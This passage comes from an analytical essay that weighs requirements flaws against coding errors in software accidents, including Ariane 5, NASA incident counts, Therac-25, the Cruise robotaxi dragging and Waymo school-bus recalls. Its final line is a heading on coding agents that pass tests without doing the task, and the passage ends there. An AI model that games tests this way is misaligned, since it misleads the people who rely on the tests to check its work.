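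In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington doubted that contracts would have prevented the accident and discussed their possible adverse effects. Ladkin agreed with much of his argument but still thought the programming language was partly to blame. He wanted a language that would force programmers to write "no handler" wherever they left an exception unhandled. Safety examiners could then look for those places and question each one, though he admitted they might still skim over them.

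Whether a handler would have helped depends on what it did. In a Usenet discussion, Condic, a software engineer, described how the problem would have looked to the engineers on Ariane 4. A value so far outside the flight profile would most likely mean a broken sensor, and the sensible response would be to hand control to the other unit, which might have a working one. A handler written on that reasoning would have done much the same as the shutdown rule. Both units would have gone offline, and the rocket would still have been lost.

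On the board's account, BH had no use after lift-off, so a handler could also have replaced the excessive value with 32,767, or stopped only the alignment function, and left the rest of the unit working. The programmer would not have needed to know Ariane 5's trajectory to write it. The board similarly recommended that the project confine exceptions to the task in which they occur and never let a sensor stop sending its best estimate. A false value might have been dangerous if Le Lann was right that BH affected the nozzles, but the board's description seems more reliable because it was based on the code and the recovered units.

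Ignoring the exception is also risky, because if the sensor really was broken, the unit would continue to steer the rocket with bad data. The answer may be to let a unit hand over control only while the other is still working. When the active unit on Ariane 5 shut down, the backup had already stopped, and two sensors are unlikely to break in the same way within a tenth of a second. A rule that the last working unit must keep going would probably have saved this flight. But it would have required a change to the specification, which called for a shutdown after any exception, so the argument for better exception handling is also an argument about what the programmers were told to do.

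### Whether an unstated assumption is a requirement

Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, collected the verdicts of programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers, found them all valid, and added another, poor risk management. In his view, the engineers were right to leave BH unprotected at the time, because their main concern was the processor's workload, but the decision became wrong when the requirements changed and nobody reviewed it. This describes the history well, but it does not explain why the verdicts differ if they are all valid.

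The classifications differ mainly over how to treat the belief that BH would always fit into 16 bits. By converting BH to 16 bits without a guard, the programmers made the software depend on the rocket not gaining too much horizontal velocity while the function was running. That is a domain assumption (K), even though it came from a decision about code and no customer or analyst had stated it. The conversion looks like a detail of the program because BH is inside the machine. A specification (S) covers only what happens up to the machine's boundary, so it would not be expected to set the number of bits for BH.

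Someone who counts this unstated assumption among the requirements will agree with Ladkin, because the assumption was true of Ariane 4 and false of Ariane 5, while the code was the same on both. Someone who counts only what the documents contain can call the missing guard a design or programming error, since other documents described Ariane 5's flight path and the software could not handle it. The board seems to have seen this difficulty, since it recommended that makers of critical equipment declare any limits on use that result from how they built it, and that reviewers identify the implicit assumptions in the code.

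If an unwritten belief can count as a domain assumption, the overflow came from a requirements flaw. But then almost any bug does. If a door lock accepts an empty password, we could say that its programmer assumed nobody would enter one. Johnson and Holloway quote Ladkin's verdict in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures* and warn of this kind of hindsight, in which people infer a requirements failure from the fact that engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it.

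A narrower test is whether the specification gave programmers enough information to see that the case could arise. The door's specification did, since an empty password is not a valid one, but Ariane 5's did not, because the partners had agreed to leave out the trajectory. If they had included it, the same code would have violated a correct specification, and the missing guard would have been an implementation error. As with Mars Polar Lander, the classification depends on what was in the document the programmers had to satisfy.

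The shutdown rule is easier to classify. It was in the specification, the program obeyed it, and it depended on the false assumption that an exception means a random fault in one unit. That assumption was also false on Ariane 4, but no software error had affected both units there. The conversion, by contrast, was safe on Ariane 4 because BH could not grow large enough to cause an overflow.

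## How often requirements are to blame: the studies and their critics

The Ariane 5 failure can be classified as a requirements error or a programming error, depending on which documents one counts. A researcher who wants to know how often requirements are to blame must first find the cases, then make that choice for each one. Daniel Jackson compared software with cars, for which the US road-safety agency records every fatal crash, about 40,000 a year, so researchers can connect risk with a car's design. No government agency is responsible for recording deaths in which software played a part, and many companies withhold even basic information about defects in their products. Researchers have therefore counted what they could get: errors from spacecraft testing, trouble reports from missions in flight, bug reports from ordinary projects and collections of published accidents.

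### Leveson's claim

In *Software safety* (1986), a survey of a field that was then fairly new, Leveson objected to models of software reliability, which usually count a failure whenever a program departs from its specification. She argued that such models leave out the main danger, because "most accidents involving software are due to errors in the software requirements specification".

Others repeated the claim in stronger terms. In their 2006 critique, Johnson and Holloway quote Ladkin, who judged the Ariane 5 failure to be a requirements error. He wrote that this did not surprise him, since over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems are requirements errors "according to a JPL study that has become folklore". Ladkin did not say which study he meant. JPL's best-known work on the subject is probably Robyn Lutz's, which covers errors that engineers found in testing, before the errors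 could cause an accident.

Leveson's own claim also became stronger. By 2020 she had examined hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, and she wrote that none of them came from wrongly implementing requirements that were "correct, complete, and safe". She allowed that such an accident could happen, but said that whenever someone blamed the software's logic for a loss, she had traced the flaw to inadequate requirements.

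The 1986 claim is easy to test in principle, by collecting accidents involving software, sorting them by cause, and seeing whether requirements account for more than half. The 2020 claim is much harder to test, because an accident refutes it only if the code departed from the requirements and the requirements also had no gaps. Few real projects could meet the second condition. Even if every accident Leveson has examined involved a coding error, her statement would still be true so long as each project had also left something out of its requirements. The statement therefore gives little support to the broader one she made beside it, that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements and not from implementation errors.

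The word "complete" raises a further difficulty. Someone determined to blame the requirements for the door lock that accepts an empty password could say that a complete set would have included a rule to reject empty input, or a second lock in case the software failed. For every accident, one can name a requirement that would have prevented it. If the lack of that requirement is enough to make the original set incomplete, no accident could refute the claim that incomplete requirements are to blame, and we learn nothing about accidents from it.

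The claim becomes testable again if we judge the requirements as they were written before the accident, as in the narrower test applied to Ariane 5. Leveson gave no such rule and did not list her hundreds of accidents, so nobody else can repeat her assessment. Her experience is still some evidence, since few people have read as many accident reports, but evidence that others can check has to come from the published counts.

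### Spacecraft errors before and after launch

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 387 software errors from two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Engineers had found all 387 during integration and system testing, when they combine the parts of a system and test the whole. Of these errors, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had led to it, and what weakness in the development process had made that mistake likely.

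How often requirements are to blame depends on whether errors are classified by the fault in the program or by the human mistake behind it. In about half the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software had a function that did not follow the functional requirements, which sounds like an implementation error. But the main cause of these faults was that developers had not recognized or understood the requirements.

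Nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind involved missing requirements, which are clearly requirements flaws. The rest are open to dispute. An error is a requirements flaw if an ambiguous requirement misled the developer, but not if the developer misread a clear one, and Lutz's category seems to include both cases.

Lutz's comparison of safety-related errors with other errors is better evidence for Leveson. The safety-related errors tended to come from inadequate requirements, while the others more often came from the design phase. Lutz sorted both groups by the same scheme, so a general tendency to blame requirements would not easily explain the difference. She also found that mistakes at the interfaces between software and the rest of the system came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them. The loss of Mars Polar Lander six years later fits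 that pattern.

Lutz and her JPL colleague Ines Carmen Mikulski then studied trouble reports filed after launch. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* covers the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft, including Galileo, Cassini and Mars Polar Lander. Operators file a report whenever a spacecraft behaves unexpectedly, even if nothing is defective. In 145 cases the remedy was outside the onboard software, for example in a procedure or the ground software. The other 44 concerned the onboard software. Engineers responded to 15 of these by changing only the code, to nine by changing the design, and to 11 by adding a new requirement. The remaining nine were mostly faulty earlier patches and reports that the researchers had not yet been able to classify.

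Lutz and Mikulski were surprised that earlier requirements had so rarely been incorrect. In all 11 cases, the engineers added something that had been missing. Seven of the additions dealt with rare events. In one, a message queue overflowed after two redundant units had both failed, and in another, debris blinded a spacecraft while it was working out its position. The other four made the software compensate for hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel that could not unfold as planned. The requirements were incomplete in that they did not cover these events, but it is a stretch to call the lack of a requirement for that particular broken panel an error. Lutz and Mikulski found it difficult to see how better work on requirements before launch could have prevented the changes, though they thought more analysis of unlikely failures was worth the effort.

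On these figures, code fixes outnumber new requirements by 15 to 11. This is weaker evidence against Leveson's claim than it appears, because Lutz and Mikulski sorted the reports by what the engineers fixed, which in the hardware cases was not what had broken. Some of the 15 code changes adjusted a timeout or a filter and may not have corrected programming mistakes. Still, nothing in the study suggests a figure near 90%.

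Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, compared the same 189 reports with 326 from the testing of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers. They each classified every report separately, then discussed their disagreements. This time they counted every report from which engineers learned something new about a requirement, and they found 65 in testing (20%) and 25 in flight (13%). In 34 of these 90 cases the software had behaved correctly, and its testers or operators had misunderstood what it was supposed to do. For example, one tester expected a component to reject commands sent while it was switched off, but it carried them out when it restarted, as required. An ordinary count of defects would leave such cases out, although these misunderstandings could be dangerous in flight.

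### Control systems and bug reports

An often-cited count for industry comes from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which reviewed failures of industrial control systems for a guide called *Out of Control*. Johnson and Holloway report that the HSE attributed 40% of the failures to requirements, 26% to hardware, 17% to the way people used the system, 11% to software bugs and 6% to maintenance. They do not say how many incidents the HSE reviewed or how it separated the categories, so the 40% is worth checking against the HSE's own text before relying on it.

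Requirements flaws account for 40% of the incidents, but that total includes incidents that began with broken hardware or operator mistakes. Requirements flaws outnumber bugs by 40 to 11. Leveson's 1986 claim was about accidents "involving software", and it is unclear whether an incident that began with broken hardware should count as one. Excluding the hardware failures raises the share for requirements to 54%, though the evidence about each incident stays the same.

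Johnson and Holloway compared two counts of bug reports. Vinter (2002) blamed requirements for 24% of more than 1,000 reports from seven projects that produced embedded real-time software, which runs inside equipment and has to respond on time. Beizer (1990) blamed requirements for 8% of more than 16,000 reports from major projects funded by the US government. Johnson and Holloway thought it unlikely that the government's projects were so much better at requirements. They explained the difference by the number of categories, since Vinter used nine at the top level and Beizer used several dozen, and a broad category includes cases that a finer scheme would put elsewhere. This is plausible, but they did not sort either set of reports by the other study's categories, which would have shown how much of the gap this explains.

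Vinter's 24% for requirements depends on how he classified the reports. He gave another 25% to "functionality", 21% to "structure" and only 5% to "implementation". (The shares as Johnson and Holloway print them add up to 103%.) A program with the wrong functionality may have followed a wrong specification or departed from a right one. If all the functionality cases counted as requirements flaws, the share would rise from 24% to 49%. Lutz and Mikulski mention a separate study with a similar result, in which Lauesen and Vinter examined 200 defect reports from one product and attributed about half to requirements. However, 27% of the reports that Vinter put under requirements concerned requirements that had changed during the project. A requirement that was right when written, and that the customer later changed, is hardly a flaw in Leveson's sense. Without these reports, the 24% drops to about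 18%.

None of these bug reports describes an accident. Developers find most bugs before anyone gets hurt, and the ones they find are not a fair sample of the ones they miss. A count of bugs shows which kinds of mistakes developers make often, which may differ from the kinds that kill people.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by the US National Research Council, gives a much smaller figure. It attributes only a tiny proportion of the failures caused by developers' mistakes to bugs, and cites 3% as the result of one study of fatal accidents. It credits the figure to *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. The report gives no other share for coding errors and no matching share for requirements. It also does not say whether the 3% refers to accidents or to deaths. The two could differ greatly, because a single airliner crash can kill hundreds of people.

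Requirements errors cannot account for all of the other 97% either. The council called them by far the largest class of problems, but it named poor user interface design as a second large class. It treated the two as related, because a confusing display often reflects a poor understanding of the user's work. It also acknowledged that it had little evidence. Running a program seldom changes it, so investigators usually have nothing like the fracture that a failed spar leaves. Often only the manufacturer has the expertise to reconstruct what happened, and it may have reasons not to.

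### NASA's 55 incidents

Prokop's dataset, which labels Ariane 5 a programming error, is better suited to testing Leveson's claim because it consists of incidents that happened while systems were in use. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting cases from 1962 to 2023 in which automation behaved unexpectedly and the software could perhaps, in hindsight, have been written differently. They found 55, of which 31 involved spacecraft, eight launch vehicles, eight aircraft and two missiles. The other six, three medical devices and three commercial systems, were added because they were well known. Seven incidents killed people, and 19 destroyed a vehicle or ended a mission.

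Prokop was mainly interested in how software fails, since that determines what kind of backup would help. In 85% of the incidents the software produced wrong output, and in 15% it stopped or produced no output. Restarting the computer would have solved the problem in four cases. She attributed the error to the code or logic in 58% of the incidents, to configurable data in 16%, to sensor input in 15% and to commands from operators in 11%.

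Two further columns of her table, the ones for missing code and poor programming, bear on the dispute about requirements. Prokop reports missing code in 40% of incidents. Her abstract puts programming errors at 16%, but her results and conclusions say 18%. Counting the rows gives this:

| Prokop's labels | Incidents | Share of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code only | 21 | 38% |
| Programming error only | 9 | 16% |
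| Both | 1 | 2% |
| Neither | 24 | 44% |

The rows therefore support the figures of 40% for missing code (22 incidents) and 18% for programming errors (ten incidents). The abstract gives 16% for programming errors, which matches the count without the one incident that has both labels, an outage of Amazon's cloud service in 2020. Prokop does not explain the discrepancy.

The largest group, with 24 incidents, is labelled neither "missing code" nor "programming error". Six of these incidents began with wrong data, six with a bad command, one with sensor input and 11 somewhere in the code or logic. The group includes the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter to a mix-up of units and the overdoses from a radiotherapy machine in Panama, which killed 15 people by Prokop's count. Counting "missing code" as the requirements share and "programming error" as the implementation share therefore classifies only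 a little over half of the dataset.

Missing code is also an unreliable measure of missing requirements. Prokop considered treating the two as the same, which would assign 40% of the incidents to the requirements phase, but she thought that in practice nobody writes requirements detailed enough to have prevented many of these errors. She gave the example of the F-22 fighter, which lost navigation and communications on its first deployment, in 2007, when its computers crashed as it crossed the international date line. She asked whether someone should have written a requirement that calculations allow for crossing the date line, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the error. Some requirements flaws also involve no missing code, because the program correctly implements a mistaken specification, as with the shutdown rule on Ariane 5. The share of incidents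 caused by requirements flaws could therefore be higher or lower than 40%.

### Hindsight, and an engine shutdown near Launceston

Prokop acknowledged judging the missing code with hindsight. Johnson and Holloway argued that people who study software accidents often do this without noticing, and so blame the requirements simply because an accident happened. This bias suits some of them, because requirements engineering has a large research community with methods to promote. A researcher can show that a method detects faults planted in a system, but it is much harder to show that engineers using the method would have found the fault behind a particular accident without knowing where to look.

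Their main example is an incident on 4 October 2002, when the fuel flow to a Boeing 717's right engine dropped to zero as the plane climbed out of Launceston, Tasmania. The crew landed safely on the other engine. A computer called an electronic engine controller regulates the fuel, and it has two channels so that one can take over if the other fails. Both channels had shut down. The controller then cut power to the fuel valve, and a spring closed it.

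The channels had failed for different reasons. In channel A, the engineers had filled the unused part of a memory chip with ones, which the chip stored as positive charges. Some of these charges changed, so the chip read some ones as zeros. The channel's checksum, a figure calculated from the stored data to reveal changes, no longer matched. In channel B, the solder had cracked at five resistors, probably because the resistors and the circuit board expanded by different amounts as they warmed.

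Channel A alone could be seen as showing a requirements flaw, since the engineers had relied on a false belief about how the memory would behave in service. Johnson and Holloway showed that the same facts also fit other labels. The choice of what to write in unused memory might belong to detailed design, which comes after the requirements. Or writing ones there might have violated an earlier requirement that the controller survive single-bit errors, in which case the requirement was fine and the people checking the design missed the violation.

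The solder matters at least as much as the memory. Both channels used the same kind of resistor, so the solder could crack on both, and the second channel gave less protection than it seemed to. Twenty days later, the left engine of the same aircraft lost power, and inspectors found cracked solder on both channels of its controller. Six days after that, an engine failed on a different aircraft, in the United States, again with cracks on both channels. The solder alone seems enough to explain these two incidents. The manufacturer issued a software change that filled the unused memory with zeros, gave instructions for reducing the stress on the resistors, and told operators to check the controllers' stored fault codes more often. None of these measures dealt with how engineers should write requirements.

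A count that allows one label per incident would leave out most of this. If the label were "requirements", the statistics would omit the solder, and a reader might conclude that better requirements would have kept all three engines running.

The example has limits as an argument against Leveson. Johnson and Holloway chose it themselves, nobody was hurt, and a component had physically broken, which makes it an unusual case for judging claims about software. They considered it typical of a larger class and named Ariane 5 as a similar interaction between software requirements and hardware, but no hardware had broken on Ariane 5 when the two units shut down. They also said that requirements matter, and mainly objected to using "requirements failure" as a label for anything that goes wrong.

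### A mistyped constant and the Therac-25

Two cases in Prokop's table test the 2020 claim more directly than any percentage. One is the 1999 launch of a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage, which put a Milstar military satellite into the wrong orbit. The satellite was lost ten days after launch. Prokop attributes the failure to a decimal error in a data file, which made the rocket lose control, and labels it a programming error. Implementation errors include wrong data as well as wrong code. If the engineers had worked out the right value and someone typed it incorrectly, the file departed from a correct specification.

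Leveson knew of this case, since the Titan loss is one of the five in her 2004 study of spacecraft accidents. She argued in 2020 that an apparent flaw in the logic always turns out to come from inadequate requirements. For the Titan, the missing requirement would have to be something like a rule that the software reject implausible constants. Such a rule is a good idea, and Lutz recommended requirements of exactly this sort for "defensive design". But it would only have been a safeguard against the typing error. Its absence explains why nothing stopped the error from reaching the rocket, though it does not make the intended value wrong. If we judge requirements by what engineers wrote beforehand, the Titan loss looks like the counterexample that Leveson says she has never seen. An investigation report might change that judgement, for instance by showing that the engineers had never clearly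 specified the value.

The Therac-25 is harder to classify. Between 1985 and 1987, this radiation machine for treating cancer gave several patients massive overdoses. Prokop counts four deaths and two lasting injuries, while the National Research Council wrote of more than five deaths. Prokop's entry links the lethal doses to how fast the operator entered data. No sensible specification would let the dose depend on typing speed, so the program was at fault.

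Leveson's defenders have a better answer for the Therac-25 than for the Titan. Engineers who had started from the hazard, an overdose, would have wanted something independent of the program to prevent it, such as a device that cuts off the beam above a set dose. On this view the requirements for the machine as a whole were incomplete, whatever the code did. The council took the accidents as evidence of both incompetent software development and a culture unaware of safety, which is compatible with errors in both the code and the requirements. The accidents are consistent with the literal 2020 claim, because the requirements were probably incomplete, but they contradict the broader statement that such accidents stem from requirements and not from implementation, because patients died from the effects of a coding error.

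The Panama overdoses show why Leveson's emphasis is still useful. The software let therapists enter invalid data without any warning, and prosecutors brought the therapists to trial for criminal negligence. The council argued that when people think only of coding errors, developers escape blame for poor specifications and confusing designs, and users get blamed unfairly. It called the accident very similar to the Therac-25's, but Prokop's table lists the Therac-25 as a programming error and Panama under neither label.

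### What the counts support

| Count | What it covers | Requirements | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutz and Mikulski | 44 critical reports about software in flight | 25% (new requirement) | 34% (code-only change) |
| HSE, as reported by Johnson and Holloway | Control-system incidents | 40% | 11% |
| Vinter | More than 1,000 bug reports | 24% | 5% ("implementation") |
| Beizer | More than 16,000 bug reports | 8% | Not given |
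| MacKenzie, as reported by the National Research Council | Fatal accidents | Not given | 3% |
| Prokop | 55 incidents, mostly in aerospace | 40% (missing code) | 18% |

No count in the table attributes more than half of its cases to requirements, so none establishes that most accidents involving software come from requirements errors. The counts do not refute that claim either, because each has large categories, such as Vinter's "functionality" and Prokop's 24 unlabelled incidents, that could raise the requirements share above half if someone re-examined the cases with Leveson's question in mind. The rows cannot be averaged because they count different things.

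The more modest claim, that requirements cause more trouble than coding errors, is better supported. It holds in three of the four rows that give both figures, by margins of roughly two to one or more. In the fourth, Lutz and Mikulski counted repairs, which are a poor guide to causes. The three favourable rows come from different industries and from people with different purposes, so the pattern is more believable than any one of the numbers. In all three, however, someone had to decide where each error began, and only Lutz and Mikulski reported that two people had done so independently. Johnson and Holloway complained that analysts in these surveys often disagree with one another. An experiment in which several analysts classified the same accident reports would tell us more than another collection of bug reports.

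The pattern also depends on the kind of software. Engineers check aircraft and spacecraft code heavily, which removes many coding errors before they can cause an accident. Ordinary commercial software gets less checking, and attackers search it for mistakes. The National Research Council found that the overwhelming majority of reported security vulnerabilities are implementation errors, which it traced to earlier decisions to use programming languages and methods that allow them. Leveson replies to the hard cases in the same way, tracing the mistake in the code to the decision that let it through. Tracing errors back is often worthwhile because the earlier decision may be easier to change. But it cannot settle what share of accidents comes from code, since nearly every coding error has some earlier decision behind it.

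## The Cruise robotaxi collision, 2023: an accident in a system with learned parts

The accidents described so far involved software that programmers wrote by hand. A robotaxi's software also has parts that developers train on recorded data. On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Enough is public about the collision to ask which kind of software was at fault.

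Most of the evidence comes from the company. Cruise (2024) filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a California regulator. The report deals mainly with what Cruise told officials after the collision, and it includes an attached technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that relied on Cruise's data. Stanford CIS (2024), a law-school research centre, warned that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published analysis is heavily redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is the main independent reading. It merged the timelines in the two documents and drew harsher conclusions from them.

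### From the crosswalk to the final stop

At about 9:29 in the evening, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off across the intersection. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

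| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | About 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.5 metres) from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands | 19.1 mph |
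| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The woman survived with severe injuries. The car stopped the second time because her body resisted its movement, causing one rear wheel to turn out of step with the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction. Koopman, citing Quinn Emanuel's report, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

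Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed, would have prevented contact. The actual command came about half a second later. Yet Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, since the software could have begun reacting two seconds before the 0.78-second mark. Koopman relies on the calculation. Exponent's estimate for human drivers is easier to accept. They take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so most would probably have hit her too.

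The second movement is less controversial. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the car moved again

When Cruise's collision detection system detected an impact, it estimated the severity from several inputs, including the type of object and the side of the car that had been hit, and then chose a response. The more serious response was an emergency stop, and the milder one was an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moved out of traffic to the edge of the road. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition, though Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

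The system located the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. The robotaxi had tracked the woman without trouble until the Nissan hit her, but within a second classification and tracking became intermittent. By the time the robotaxi hit her, she was so low and close that its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which called for the milder response.

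The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have met the rule by staying where it was. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

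### Which part erred

| Part | Trained or designed | On 2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of how road users will move | Trained (deep learning) | Correctly predicted that the woman would clear the lane, and gave her and the Nissan paths consistent with a collision |
| Classification and tracking | Probably trained, at least in part | Lost her after the first collision and put her beside the car |
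| Planning of the car's own path | Not clear from the published text | Checked her path and the Nissan's against its own, but not against each other |
| Response to a collision | Designed | Called for a pull-over after a side impact |
| Map | Labelled data | Had the lane edge in the wrong place |

Exponent identifies only the prediction model as a deep learning model, and redactions hide much of its description of perception. Developers of driverless cars usually train the models that classify objects in camera and lidar data, but the code that links these detections into a track may be conventional.

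The prediction model seems to have worked, but the way the rest of the software used its output is more questionable. The robotaxi sped up the whole time the woman was crossing its lane because the model predicted, correctly, that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman nevertheless considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's vehicle code, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed for the pedestrian's safety. A more accurate prediction would not have changed that. The planning software needed a requirement to be careful near people on foot even when it expected to miss them. It also needed a requirement to respond when two other road users were about to collide beside it, which the model's output indicated almost two seconds before the collision.

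The tracking software clearly made an error. If the system had placed the woman in front of the car, it would have made an emergency stop. One could therefore attribute the failure to the perception software and consider the designed rule sound.

The formula K, S ⊢ R shows why that is too generous to the rule. This is a reconstruction, since much of the collision protocol is not public:

- R: after a collision, the car does not move if moving could injure someone.
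- S: after a frontal impact with a person, the car makes an emergency stop and stays put, and after a side impact it may pull over.
- K: the recorded side of impact is the real one, and a person hit on the side is clear of the car.

The first half of K was false on 2 October. It was also unreliable, because the system took the location from tracking data at the moment when the person was most likely to be hidden from the lidar. The second half is doubtful even when the tracking is correct, because someone struck by the side of a car can fall under its wheels.

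Under the rule, the system treated everything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent classification had not contributed to the second movement. The rule allowed the car to move even though the system was already treating the collision as one that might have hit a person.

I can find no provision in the published description for a person under the car. The system could place an impact at the front, rear, left or right, but not underneath. There were still signs that the pedestrian was there. The anti-lock brakes activated as the wheel went over her, and her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera until the end. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them. Better perception might have helped, but only if a rule then required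 the car to stay still.

A component's wrong output is an implementation error when engineers can write a specification that the component will always meet. The tracker's job was to report where things were, but nobody can write such a specification for a tracker, because it will sometimes be wrong, particularly when its sensors can't see the object. Its developers can at best measure how often. The collision rule therefore had to allow for wrong positions. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and Koopman took this as a reason to look beyond implementation defects to "functional insufficiencies", cases in which a system works as built but its design is inadequate for the situation.

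The map is a better candidate for an implementation error. A mislabelled lane edge is wrong data, like the mistyped constant on the Titan rocket, and with a correct label the car would probably have stayed where it was. But it would have stayed because it was already in the outer lane, not because a woman was underneath it. In an inner lane, the same rule would have sent it across the road with her still there. Koopman thinks that map errors are inevitable and that a system has to tolerate them.

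So I would class the dragging mainly as a requirements flaw. A trained component may have supplied the wrong position, but people wrote the rule that made the car move in response. Koopman suggests that after a likely collision with a person, the car should wait until remote staff have assessed the situation, which would not require a better tracker. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a follow-up paper, adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

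Pulling over had a purpose, since a stopped car can cause another crash. San Francisco officials had also complained for some time about Cruise's cars blocking roads and emergency crews, and a rule that kept the car still after every bump would have made that worse. But a rule that kept it still only when it had probably hit a person would rarely have applied, because Cruise had driven more than five million miles before this collision, its first to injure a pedestrian.

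### The recall

On 7 November 2023, Cruise filed a recall of the software in 950 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In its recall report, Cruise said the defect was in the collision detection subsystem, which might make the car pull over when "a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". This could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

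The remedy was an over-the-air software update, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023). Cruise claimed that an updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes this claim without an independent test of it. Neither document explains how the update would have done this. Cruise could have rewritten the rule so that the car stays put after any collision with a person, changed the code that estimates the side of impact, or retrained a perception model. The update did change the behaviour required of the car in this situation. Cruise named the collision subsystem, not the tracker or the prediction model, which suggests but does not prove that it changed the rule or the code around it.

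The recall did not change how the software handled the approach to the crosswalk. NHTSA had opened its investigation on 16 October 2023 to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. It reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which had ended in a collision and three in an injury. It closed the case in January 2025. By then Cruise had gone out of business and none of its software was driving on public roads, so nobody had to decide whether the software should have slowed down earlier.

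### Waymo and the school buses

A later recall is a clearer example of a faulty rule. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while the signals were still active. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and attributes the behaviour to a feature meant to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was yielding to a bus, the software would calculate that the car might be impeding the bus and move it out of the way.

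The cars had already responded to the bus, so perception was not the main problem. The software had two sensible requirements, to wait for a school bus and to keep out of its way, and it gave precedence to the wrong one. The feature had been there for some time without causing this, but it became dangerous with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo's engineers seem to have assumed that a car waiting for a school bus would not register as an obstruction to it, and the new prediction method made that false. Similarly, old code in Ariane 5 became unsafe when something around it changed.

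Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. Between 5 and 17 November it installed an update so that the software no longer prioritised moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo described this as a change to a priority, which is a matter of requirements.

The fix may not have been enough. In 2026 NHTSA opened a query into its adequacy, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The regulator has yet to establish what caused the later incidents, but federal accident investigators have described one of them. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that on 12 January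 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Requiring a car to wait for human confirmation, as Koopman proposed for Cruise, assumes that the person will answer correctly.

Other recalls are harder to classify. Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways in April and May 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as wrongly prioritizing other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which leaves unclear how much the fault lay in the rules and how much in perception. The fault is clearer in an April 2026 incident on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. An empty Waymo car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but responded wrongly by continuing at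 reduced speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that left this response unchanged. While its engineers work on a permanent fix, Waymo has restricted its cars from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, so that they are less likely to encounter such water.

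## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task: reward misspecification

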